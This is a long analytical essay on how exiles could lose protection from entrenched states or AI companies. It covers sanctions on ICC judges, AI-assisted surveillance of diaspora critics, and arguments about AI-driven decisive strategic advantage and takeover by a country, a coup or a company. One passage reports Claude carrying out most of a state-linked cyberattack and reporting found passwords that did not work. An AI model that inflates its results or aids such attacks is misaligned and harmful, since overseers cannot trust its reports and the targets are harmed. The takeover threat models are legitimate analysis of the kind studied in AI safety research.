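American companies had to comply because the order binds them wherever their customers live, and that alone explains what happened to the cards. The European Central Bank found that international systems, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, handled about 61% of card payments in the euro area in 2022, and 13 euro countries had no domestic alternative.

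American law does not generally govern a euro payment between two European banks. But almost every large bank needs access to dollars, which it gets through accounts at banks in the United States. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that foreign banks and companies fear losing that access if they ignore the sanctions. The order also allows Washington to sanction foreigners who give a listed person material support. A judge's current account earns a bank very little, so even a small risk to its dollar business can outweigh that income. Many banks also screen payments automatically against sanctions lists, so a payment can be refused without anyone deciding to refuse it. Lawyers use the term over-compliance for banks doing more than the law requires.

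The United States can add another name to the list with almost no effort. Most governments could not do the same, because few businesses abroad would care about losing access to those countries' banking systems. They can instead accuse an exile of money laundering or financing terrorism and hope that a cautious bank closes the account. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers now treat this practice as a separate kind of transnational repression.

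The effect on the court's work is harder to establish. Kai Ambos, a law professor at Göttingen, speculates that fear of sanctions explains why so little is heard about the case against Netanyahu and why Germany put forward no candidate in the next election of judges. He also points out that France and Canada can do more for their judges than weaker countries can. The judges have continued to hear cases, and the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was due to open on 30 November 2026.

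On 18 August 2026 Washington also sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, bringing the number of listed officials to 13. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. The court had spent months preparing for this, according to the Straits Times' *US imposes sanctions on International Criminal Court*. It had been replacing Microsoft software, after its prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025, and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance.

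The full effect has not yet arrived, because temporary American licences let certain services continue until 7 April 2027. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), a briefing for the annual meeting of the court's members, calls this delay an ultimatum, since the United States has invited those members to propose a solution in the meantime. Some members have reportedly considered exempting heads of state, or the citizens of countries that never joined the court. EFE's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar "todas las medidas necesarias"* (2026) reports that the European Union told the same meeting on 2 December that it was ready to take all necessary measures, but announced none. A month earlier, the EU had still not activated its law for shielding European firms from foreign sanctions.

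Russia, whose president is wanted by the International Criminal Court, has convicted several of the court's judges and prosecutors in their absence. After a summit in the autumn of 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that the court and bodies like it should not "abuse their jurisdiction". People pursued by one great power have usually looked to another for protection, but the three largest military powers agree on this question, so the court has to rely on its 125 member states.

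American courts have restrained the government a little, a check an entrenched ruler would not face. In 2025 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, barred the government from applying the order to two American law professors who had been helping the prosecutor. On 23 November 2026 he refused to suspend the sanctions on Prost and two of her colleagues but let one of their claims proceed. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* also reports a separate ruling in which he protected people who want to submit evidence to the court.

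Sanctions already take so little effort to impose that AI can do little to make them easier. But it could make them more harmful if people come to depend on a few AI services for work, study and dealings with the state, as they now depend on two card networks. Guillou, who is 50, says he copes because he remembers how to live without the internet. He thinks the same sanctions would be "a true civil death" for a 25-year-old.

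### Relatives, spyware and harassment

The easiest method is to threaten an exile's family at home. The relatives live within reach of the state's own police, so no foreign government has to cooperate or even find out. For *On My Campus, I Am Afraid* (2024), Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong who were studying in Europe and North America. Nearly a third said that Chinese officials had harassed their families to stop them criticising the government. Several of these students had done no more than attend a protest. The sample was small and not random.

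To threaten critics abroad through their families, a regime first has to work out who is speaking. An exiled party leader uses his own name, but a student at a demonstration may be wearing a mask, and someone who posts under a pseudonym has to be matched to a household back home. That takes a lot of reading. Suppose 100,000 emigrants each write ten posts a day. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each post could read 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the job would take about 350 clerks. An AI model could read the same million posts for around twenty dollars a day at 2025 prices for developers' smallest models. It would make mistakes, but a regime willing to frighten innocent families may not mind many of them.

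Some evidence suggests that governments are trying this. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for calls for protests against China in Western countries. The users said the tool sent its findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that another user had asked for help planning a system to check the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people against police records.

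OpenAI's report of February 2026 described a user, linked by the company to Chinese law enforcement, who had been using ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to harass critics abroad. Operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn one dissident that his statements were illegal, and had forged court documents to get an account taken down. The campaign needed hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but AI can already do some of this work well, such as writing messages in the voice of an American official. OpenAI's reports cover only what people typed into its own products, and a government using its own models would leave no such record.

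Reading an exile's private messages has cost much more. In a price list the *New York Times* published in 2016, NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, charged governments $650,000 to break into ten phones, plus a $500,000 installation fee. At that price a regime reserves spyware for people it considers important. Even so, at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, according to a 2024 American intelligence assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service. The assessment also predicted that governments would use generative AI against critics abroad. The 2025 and 2026 editions don't discuss transnational repression, which may reflect a change of priorities in Washington more than any change in the threat.

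A state can get into a phone or computer more cheaply by tricking its owner. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists, described one such attempt in *Weaponized Words* (2025). In March 2025, senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation based in Munich, received emails that seemed to come from a partner group and asked them to try out a Uyghur-language text editor, which contained malware. The malware was unremarkable, but the attackers understood the community well enough to choose a tool its members would want. AI could do much of the research and writing needed to target every member of an organisation in this way, instead of only its leaders.

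AI is beginning to do the technical work as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and that the model had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. None of the reported targets was an exile group. But exile groups rarely have security staff, so methods that can break into even a few large companies should work on them.

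Past regimes could closely watch only some of their exiles. Stalin could spend years and a good deal of money on Trotsky, but he could not have read the letters of every Russian in Paris. AI removes much of the protection that ordinary exiles got from being too numerous and obscure to follow. It has less effect on an exile whose relatives have also left and whose host country will not cooperate, because the regime still has to send someone to capture or kill him.

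## If the dominant state is the one entrenched

Exiles from the Soviet Union could rely on the United States for refuge because Moscow could not force it to give them up. If a ruler entrenched himself in the world's strongest state, and AI kept that state pulling ahead, other governments might eventually be unable to refuse his demands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough of an advantage in technology and other respects to take over the world completely.

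The obvious way for a state to become dominant is through weapons. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. If he is right, other governments could lose the power to protect exiles without ever being threatened.

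### Growth that speeds up

Economies have recently grown at a roughly steady rate, doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. Davidson expects AGI to change this. At present, a country that doubles its output cannot also double its workforce. With AGI and capable robots as workers, it could spend the extra output on building more of them, which would produce still more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy expanded.

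Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds growth. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that k is 0.001, that time runs in years, and that the leader starts with an output of 50 and the follower with 25. The leader then starts out growing at 5% a year and the follower at 2.5%.

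| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 15 | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| 19 | 1,000 | 48 | 21 |

Both countries are on the same path, with the follower twenty years behind. The follower reaches 50, the leader's starting point, in year 20, when the leader's output becomes infinite under the equation. No real economy could follow the curve that far, but Davidson's argument only requires growth to become very fast before it hits a limit. In another of his examples, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which puts it about fourteen years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If both economies later doubled every two years, a fourteen-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times the size of the follower's.

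Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He was modelling AI that takes over about a twentieth of work tasks, so his estimate is weak evidence about AI that could do all of them. A theoretical paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) is more relevant to Davidson's case. It shows that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth however productive everything else becomes. If mines and power stations still took years to build, a country with a billion AI engineers would have to wait for them. The leader might then grow only a little faster than everyone else, and the gap would widen slowly or not at all.

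### Trade and foreign suppliers

The equation assumes that each country relies entirely on its own output. But countries that trade with one another grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and tried to outgrow everyone else, the other countries, with about three times its output, could trade among themselves and would outgrow it instead. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

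He thinks the leading AI country could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share from 25% to about 73%. The same calculation would raise China's share from a fifth to two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, because Britain took four centuries, built an empire, and still finished with far less than half of world output.

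A bloc could start closer to the threshold. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, according to Davidson's figures. If Britain or Japan left, the others' combined share would fall below half.

The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an American government that cut off all trade would have to reproduce decades of ASML's work. Davidson replies that a break in trade would hurt everyone. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, a leader that had produced more than half of the world's total would still do so. Threatening to cut off trade might be enough to win the leader a deal that preserved its lead, or it could cut its ties gradually. If its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss.

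This reply assumes that the damage would fall evenly, which it might not. The leader's growth would depend on chips more than anyone else's, so losing ASML could hurt it most. ASML could also wait a few months and sell to whichever country was second in AI. A host state that controlled such a supplier would have leverage, at least until the leader learned to do without the supplier.

### Copying the leader

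A third objection, which Davidson finds the hardest to answer, is that the leader has to discover new technology while everyone else can copy it. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. Such copying is already common in AI. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had longer to work on a problem. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon produced one, R1, by copying and improving on American training methods. Companies can also train their own models on the answers of a rival's model, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

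Trade would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more.

Each such sale would enrich the American seller but also help other countries learn how the technology works, and the seller has no reason to count that against the sale. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to keep blocking profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks this would take a very large and well-coordinated effort. He expects the technology to spread a great deal by default and says this is the part of his argument he is least sure of.

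Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion, because people leak secrets and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, six months would bring fifty years of ordinary progress, and a copy would be obsolete before anyone finished it. Leaks would also stop once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. Kokotajlo therefore believes that a lead of several months could be enough, even for a fairly small country, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

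Davidson answers that other countries would have powerful AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how good the followers' AI would be in the months that mattered. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called one of the key arguments in his 2019 essay on the subject "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

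### The United States and China

The American lead over China is roughly as long as the lead Kokotajlo and Davidson were arguing about. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap in computing power looked wider. In Epoch's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the total capacity and China had 15%, though the survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters.

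A seven-month gap matters little if AI improves at its present pace, since DeepSeek could close much of it by copying. But if AI began to do most AI research, the leader might make years of progress in those seven months. Davidson thinks China might overtake the United States if building the strongest AI required a massive expansion of industry.

The United States and China would reach dominance from different starting points. American companies compete with one another and can take their government to court, which makes central control of technology difficult. The Chinese Communist Party has much more authority over companies, but it allowed DeepSeek to publish R1 for anyone in the world to download. Neither government has yet behaved as if its main aim were to outgrow everyone else, although American export controls on AI chips are a step in that direction.

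### When an early lead lasts

Copying has eroded most technological leads in the past, but AI could be an exception under some conditions. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models competition between a leading bloc and a following one. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

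When hardware is plentiful, four numbers decide what happens to a lead. Two of them, λₓ and λ_z, are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use change by themselves. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up. The third, β, measures how much the leader's AI improves because people use it more. The fourth, ρ, measures how much better AI leads to wider use. If λₓ and λ_z are both negative, the lead fades when

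λₓλ_z > βρ

which means that catching up outweighs the feedback between quality and use. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, both rates are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.0625 and the right side 0.005, so the lead disappears. In his "flywheel" scenario, both rates are −0.2, but β and ρ are 0.9. The left side is then 0.04 and the right side 0.81, so the lead keeps growing although the follower is copying steadily.

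Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of three months to two years. About a fifth of the runs ended in convergence. Between 39% and 62% produced a hundredfold income gap within twenty years, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of those cases, λₓ was positive, meaning that better AI directly sped up the leader's progress in AI, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

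These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the values Sytsma allowed. He drew λₓ uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion, which in his model guarantees a widening gap. He also assumed that AI could fully replace human labour and left out alliances and other political responses.

Comparisons between the runs are more informative. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years barely changed how many runs converged, but it made the extreme gaps more common. This gives Kokotajlo some support, since a short lead could be enough if AI progress accelerated further progress, but even a two-year lead would fade if followers could catch up faster than this feedback widened the gap.

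Sytsma also tested restrictions that the follower imposed only after the leader had become five times richer. His strongest package, which limited the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the runs with one. Host states that waited to see whether an entrenched regime was really pulling away could therefore act too late to stop it.

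### Resources in space

Even a very large lead might not last forever. Once the leader had discovered everything useful, its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. An exile community willing to wait generations might therefore still have some hope of finding a strong patron.

Davidson describes a way the leader could prevent this. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead in technology when it became possible to collect the rest could take most of it and keep it permanently, even after losing its technological lead. Suppose the leader had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources. Other countries could later learn to build everything the leader built, but they would have only a tenth of the solar system's energy and materials to build it with.

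It is less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything. Other countries would see the danger and might resist, but the first country to arrive might win before they could. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and China have joined, forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a ruler who had already ignored his own constitution would probably ignore the treaty too.

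### A coup that also weakens the hosts

The growth argument assumes that someone can stop all of a country's companies from sharing technology, which is hard when companies compete and courts are independent. Davidson suggests that a small group could do this after a coup. If the group used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, it could block any sale that helped other countries catch up. People who seize power this way may also want more of it, and so be more willing than an elected government to accept slower growth now in return for dominance later.

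The coup that drove people into exile could therefore also begin to weaken the countries that took them in, even if nobody threatened those countries. Their governments might sincerely intend to protect the exiles, but ten years later be too weak to refuse the regime anything.

Host states would have some time before the gap opened. In the worked example above, the ratio only rises from 2 to 3 in the first ten years. In Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to open on average. Host states would be strongest relative to the regime in the first years after a coup, when they could also still withhold chipmaking machines from it.

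Some exiles might slow the process. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who had found refuge in Britain from the Nazis, worked out that a uranium bomb small enough for an aircraft was possible. Engineers who fled a coup in the leading AI state could bring technical knowledge to its rivals, which would give the rivals a selfish reason to admit them and the new ruler a reason to close the border before they left. If Kokotajlo is right that AI systems will eventually do all the important research, later exiles would have little such knowledge to bring.

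The Chinese Communist Party could gain this kind of control without a coup by tightening the authority it already has. Chinese exiles have been settling abroad for decades, many of them in the democracies that a dominant China would surpass in power.

### Whether nuclear weapons would preserve a rival

A state can resist a much richer one if it can make an attack too dangerous. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even enormous growth driven by AI would not let a country conquer a state that could still destroy some of the attacker's cities. A state with nuclear weapons can do this without first defeating the attacker's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make an American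 invasion very unlikely.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a similar objection to Davidson's argument. He pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. Davidson agreed that he should have dealt with this, but replied that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to destroy or disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

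Fearon doubts that AI would enable the dominant state to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same moment. Nobody could test the plan beforehand, so even a superintelligent AI could not easily estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys, or move its missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where enemy submarines could not follow. If the attacker built a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon admits that none of this would help if AI could control people's minds.

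Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected them more than any technical barrier has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always overwhelm the defence. A country whose AI did most of its engineering might build the interceptor for $100,000 while its rival still paid the old price for missiles. The first country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines and underwater drones that follow them. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

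Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. Research and administration account for between about half and 70% of spending at the two American rocket companies whose accounts he examines, so total costs would fall by that much if AI did all of that work for free. To reach a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to reduce spending on materials, components and manufacturing by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale gives reasons to expect savings there too, including that a navigation device with a few thousand dollars' worth of parts can sell for over $100,000. But cheap interceptors would still not stop a bomb that arrived by boat, and they would not help the attacker confirm that it had found every submarine.

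Deterrence looks likely to survive a moderate AI lead, but nobody can say whether it would survive one as large as in Davidson's argument. If deterrence failed, a rival state would no longer provide a refuge. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state whose AI undermined deterrence could become "unrivalled" in its power to coerce others.

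### What deterrence would do for an exile

A surviving deterrent protects an exile much less than it protects the state that shelters him. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome is willing to run the higher risk. A government will run a high risk to avoid conquest but is unlikely to do so for a foreign dissident, so the dominant state could still use trade or technology to press for his return. The sheltering state's missiles also wouldn't stop the dominant state from reading his messages or threatening his parents.

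Deterrence would also protect the regime. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so no outside army could return American or Chinese exiles to power as the Allied armies returned the Norwegians in 1945. A rival could keep the exiles alive and refuse to recognise the regime, but it could not safely invade. If the regime's soldiers and officials were machines, the exiles could not hope for them to defect either.

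The number of nuclear-armed states that would take an exile also depends on which state is dominant. Chinese exiles could look to the United States, Britain or France. Americans fleeing an entrenched government could try Britain or France, but both are American allies and would first have to break with Washington. China and Russia would be more willing to defy Washington, as Russia did when it gave Edward Snowden asylum, but they imprison their own dissidents.

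### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

A rival that could not safely invade might still try to stop the leader from getting so far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage another state's attempt to gain control over them with AI, first with cyberattacks on the systems that train its models and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage any state from bidding for dominance.

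The threat works only if rivals can see how far the leader has got and are willing to act early. Pimpale thinks sabotage would stop working once the leader had trained sufficiently capable systems. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, stresses that leaders respond to what they believe about AI, so a state could also attack because it wrongly thought a rival was close to disarming it.

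Exiles would have little influence over any of this. Sabotage would have to come before the leading state was out of reach, which could be before a coup or before anyone had fled. A rival would also be reacting to the power of that state's AI, whoever governed the country. If an elected American government agreed to limit its AI projects to avoid sabotage, the people behind a later coup would have less powerful AI to use. That would help the exiles more than anything a rival could do for them afterwards.

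### Living under a rival's protection

Exiles who depend on a rival state lose some of their freedom to act. In April 1961 the CIA landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. The agency kept the exiles' political leaders, who were supposed to form Cuba's next government, isolated at an airfield near Miami while a New York public relations firm issued statements about the invasion in their names. The leaders learned from the radio that the landing had begun.

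Exiles who depend on a rival state can also lose their standing at home. The Iranian Mujahedeen fought on Saddam Hussein's side in the Iran-Iraq War, which killed hundreds of thousands of people, and many Iranians have never forgiven them. Americans in Beijing who opposed an entrenched president, or Chinese dissidents who took money from Washington, would face the same accusation of serving an enemy. If the rival had also sabotaged their country's data centres, people at home would find the accusation easier to believe.

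Being accused of working for a foreign power does not always ruin an exile. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train on his way home from Switzerland, hoping he would take Russia out of the First World War. In July the Russian government accused him of being a German agent, and he fled to Finland. By November he was in power. Many Russian soldiers cared more about peace than about who had helped him, and they had stopped obeying their officers. A ruler with an automated army would not have to worry about what soldiers wanted.

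## If an AI company is the one entrenched

A dissident who flees her country may still depend on the same AI company for her email, her translation software and the AI system she works with. The company has no territory she can leave and no police to send after her, so she is outside its power if she can work, communicate and deal with officials without its services. A state that shelters her needs to be more independent than she does. If it cannot pay pensions, run hospitals and defend its networks without the company, the company's managers can pressure it to turn away people they object to.

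A company can also have an entrenched ruler. A chief executive normally answers to a board, shareholders, courts and regulators. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, argues that a privately built AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Even if it obeyed the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. If courts and regulators could not remove him either, he would be entrenched in the same sense as a dictator.

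### The company and its home state

How much danger the company's opponents are in depends mainly on its relations with the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

The company might refuse its home government's orders and go unpunished. The home state would then have its own dispute with the company, and might be the best place for the company's opponents to go.

Or the company might capture its home state by putting its own people in office or by making ministries so dependent on its systems that they cannot refuse it anything. It could then use the state's police, extradition treaties, sanctions and perhaps an army.

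The company might also carry out its government's orders against customers all over the world. The United States used Anthropic this way in June 2026. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that an export-control directive required the company to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said it had received no specific details. It also said that rival models were similarly good at finding minor bugs in code, according to the British radio station LBC (2026). Customers in Europe lost access to the models, and their governments had no say.

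An exile has to deal with both the company and the state, whichever controls the other. The police could use the company's records to identify who wrote an anonymous post, and the state's sanctions could scare other businesses out of helping her. She might not be able to tell from abroad which was in charge, but the answer affects how her exile could end. A government that commands a company can lose an election or a lawsuit, and its successor can withdraw the orders. An election may change nothing if the company controls the government.

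### Whether a company could outgrow its own government

Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a single government or a group of governments to become a de facto world government by building AGI. The company's home state starts with far more soldiers and weapons, can watch what the company is doing, and can seize it once it looks dangerous. Forethought expects the state to intervene, resulting in a hastily set up government project. The company's opponents might then face a dominant state instead.

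The home state has to notice the danger in time and be willing to act. In an appendix to his Forethought essay on countries outgrowing the world, Davidson describes how a company might keep the state from stopping it. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors, then using its lead to attract investment and buy most of the world's compute. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. Meanwhile it would fight antitrust cases, warn politicians that interference would wreck the economy, and try to make the government depend on its services.

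It would then control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, but it would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. He supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left before a competitor catches up. If its robots and factories could double their own number every month, it would finish with

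$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. Davidson would bet against doubling that fast immediately after AGI, when he expects it to take about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. It would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing in the meantime. He has since come to think the company's chances are better, because its AI might by then have improved far beyond AGI. A company is also better coordinated than a country, so it would find it easier to refuse sales that helped others copy its technology. He still considers a company less likely than a country to outgrow the world, and calls the outcome plausible but unlikely.

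A company could close off refuges long before it owned half the world's capital. With a monopoly on the best AI, it could threaten to withdraw the systems that a host country's hospitals and tax offices ran on. The threat would last only as long as the monopoly, which in Davidson's account might be months or years. But a government could hand over many refugees in that time.

### The East India Company

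The English East India Company, which London merchants founded in 1600 to trade with Asia, is the best-known case of a company that became a government. In 1765, after defeating the Mughal emperor's forces, it obtained from him the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men.

Britain could have stopped this but had reasons not to. Many members of Parliament owned the company's stock, and men who had made fortunes in Bengal bought seats in the House of Commons. From 1767 the company also paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. Parliament began to supervise the company seriously in 1773, when the company needed a government loan to survive, and in 1784 created a board to oversee its political decisions. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, after a large rebellion in India the year before.

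The British state eventually prevailed over the East India Company, as Forethought's argument predicts, and it never had to fight the company. But it took over 93 years after the company gained Bengal's taxes, while the AI company in Davidson's scenario would need only months or years to entrench itself. Ministers in the 1760s waited about half a year for a letter from Calcutta, whereas an AI company's home government could inspect data centres a short flight away. That government might, however, have much less time to decide what to do.

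The company also skipped the step that Davidson finds hardest, building up an economy of its own, because it could tax one that already existed. An AI company might do something similar if other people's factories could not run without its systems.

Some people found refuge from the company. It discouraged missionaries in its territory for fear of unrest, so in 1800 the Baptist William Carey joined colleagues at Serampore, a small Danish settlement near Calcutta. They set up a printing press there under the Danish governor's protection. But Denmark could not defend the settlement, and British forces occupied it in 1801 and again in 1808, during wars unrelated to the missionaries. Denmark sold it to the company in 1845. The mission carried on, but its refuge had depended on Britain staying at peace with Denmark.

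James Silk Buckingham found a safer refuge in Britain. The company expelled him from Calcutta in 1823 because his newspaper criticised its officials. In London he started another journal and campaigned against the company's monopoly, and in 1833 he sat in the Parliament that ended its right to trade. The company had friends in that Parliament but did not control it. If the company had controlled Parliament, Buckingham would have been no better off in London than in Calcutta.

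### The prosecutor's email

Accounts differ on who cut off the Microsoft email of Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, after the United States sanctioned him. According to the Associated Press' *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa* (2025), Microsoft cancelled the address. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true, since the court was the customer and Khan was one of its users. Neither Smith nor the court would explain how Khan had lost access.

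Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, was more specific in the British Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off. Martin Wrigley, an MP, objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account and that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions. Milward accepted that Microsoft had followed them, but said the court, like Parliament, switches its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that the court made the decisions about access.

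On either account, Khan lost his email because of an order from Washington, which could happen without any dispute between him and Microsoft. heise online reports that Microsoft's lawyers have since concluded that the company only supplies a platform, and that customers must decide which employees may use it. That reasoning would let a host keep an exile's account open if the American government accepted it.

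Microsoft has also cut off part of a government without an order from Washington. In September 2025 it disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and decides, like every company, what to offer its customers. Many people approved of his reasons, but an executive with worse ones could use the same freedom to cut off a government that sheltered his critics.

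### Who may use an AI model

AI companies already choose their customers by location and ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data with the intelligence services. The rule applies regardless of how a company behaves, so a Chinese dissident working for a Chinese-owned business in Singapore would lose access at work.

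OpenAI decided to cut off the programming tool Cursor after SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that Cursor would lose access to OpenAI's models on 12 November and would get no new ones before then. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

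Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Users could also have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

The cut-off never happened, because OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day it was due to end. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that also added OpenAI's most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind, and reports speculation that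 it wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. Cursor had other suppliers for most of its work and an owner with a great deal to offer OpenAI, whereas an exile newspaper that lost its translation software would have neither.

### What a host could do

If a provider cuts a person off, that person can find another provider or go without. A government can also pass laws, seize property and run its own AI systems.

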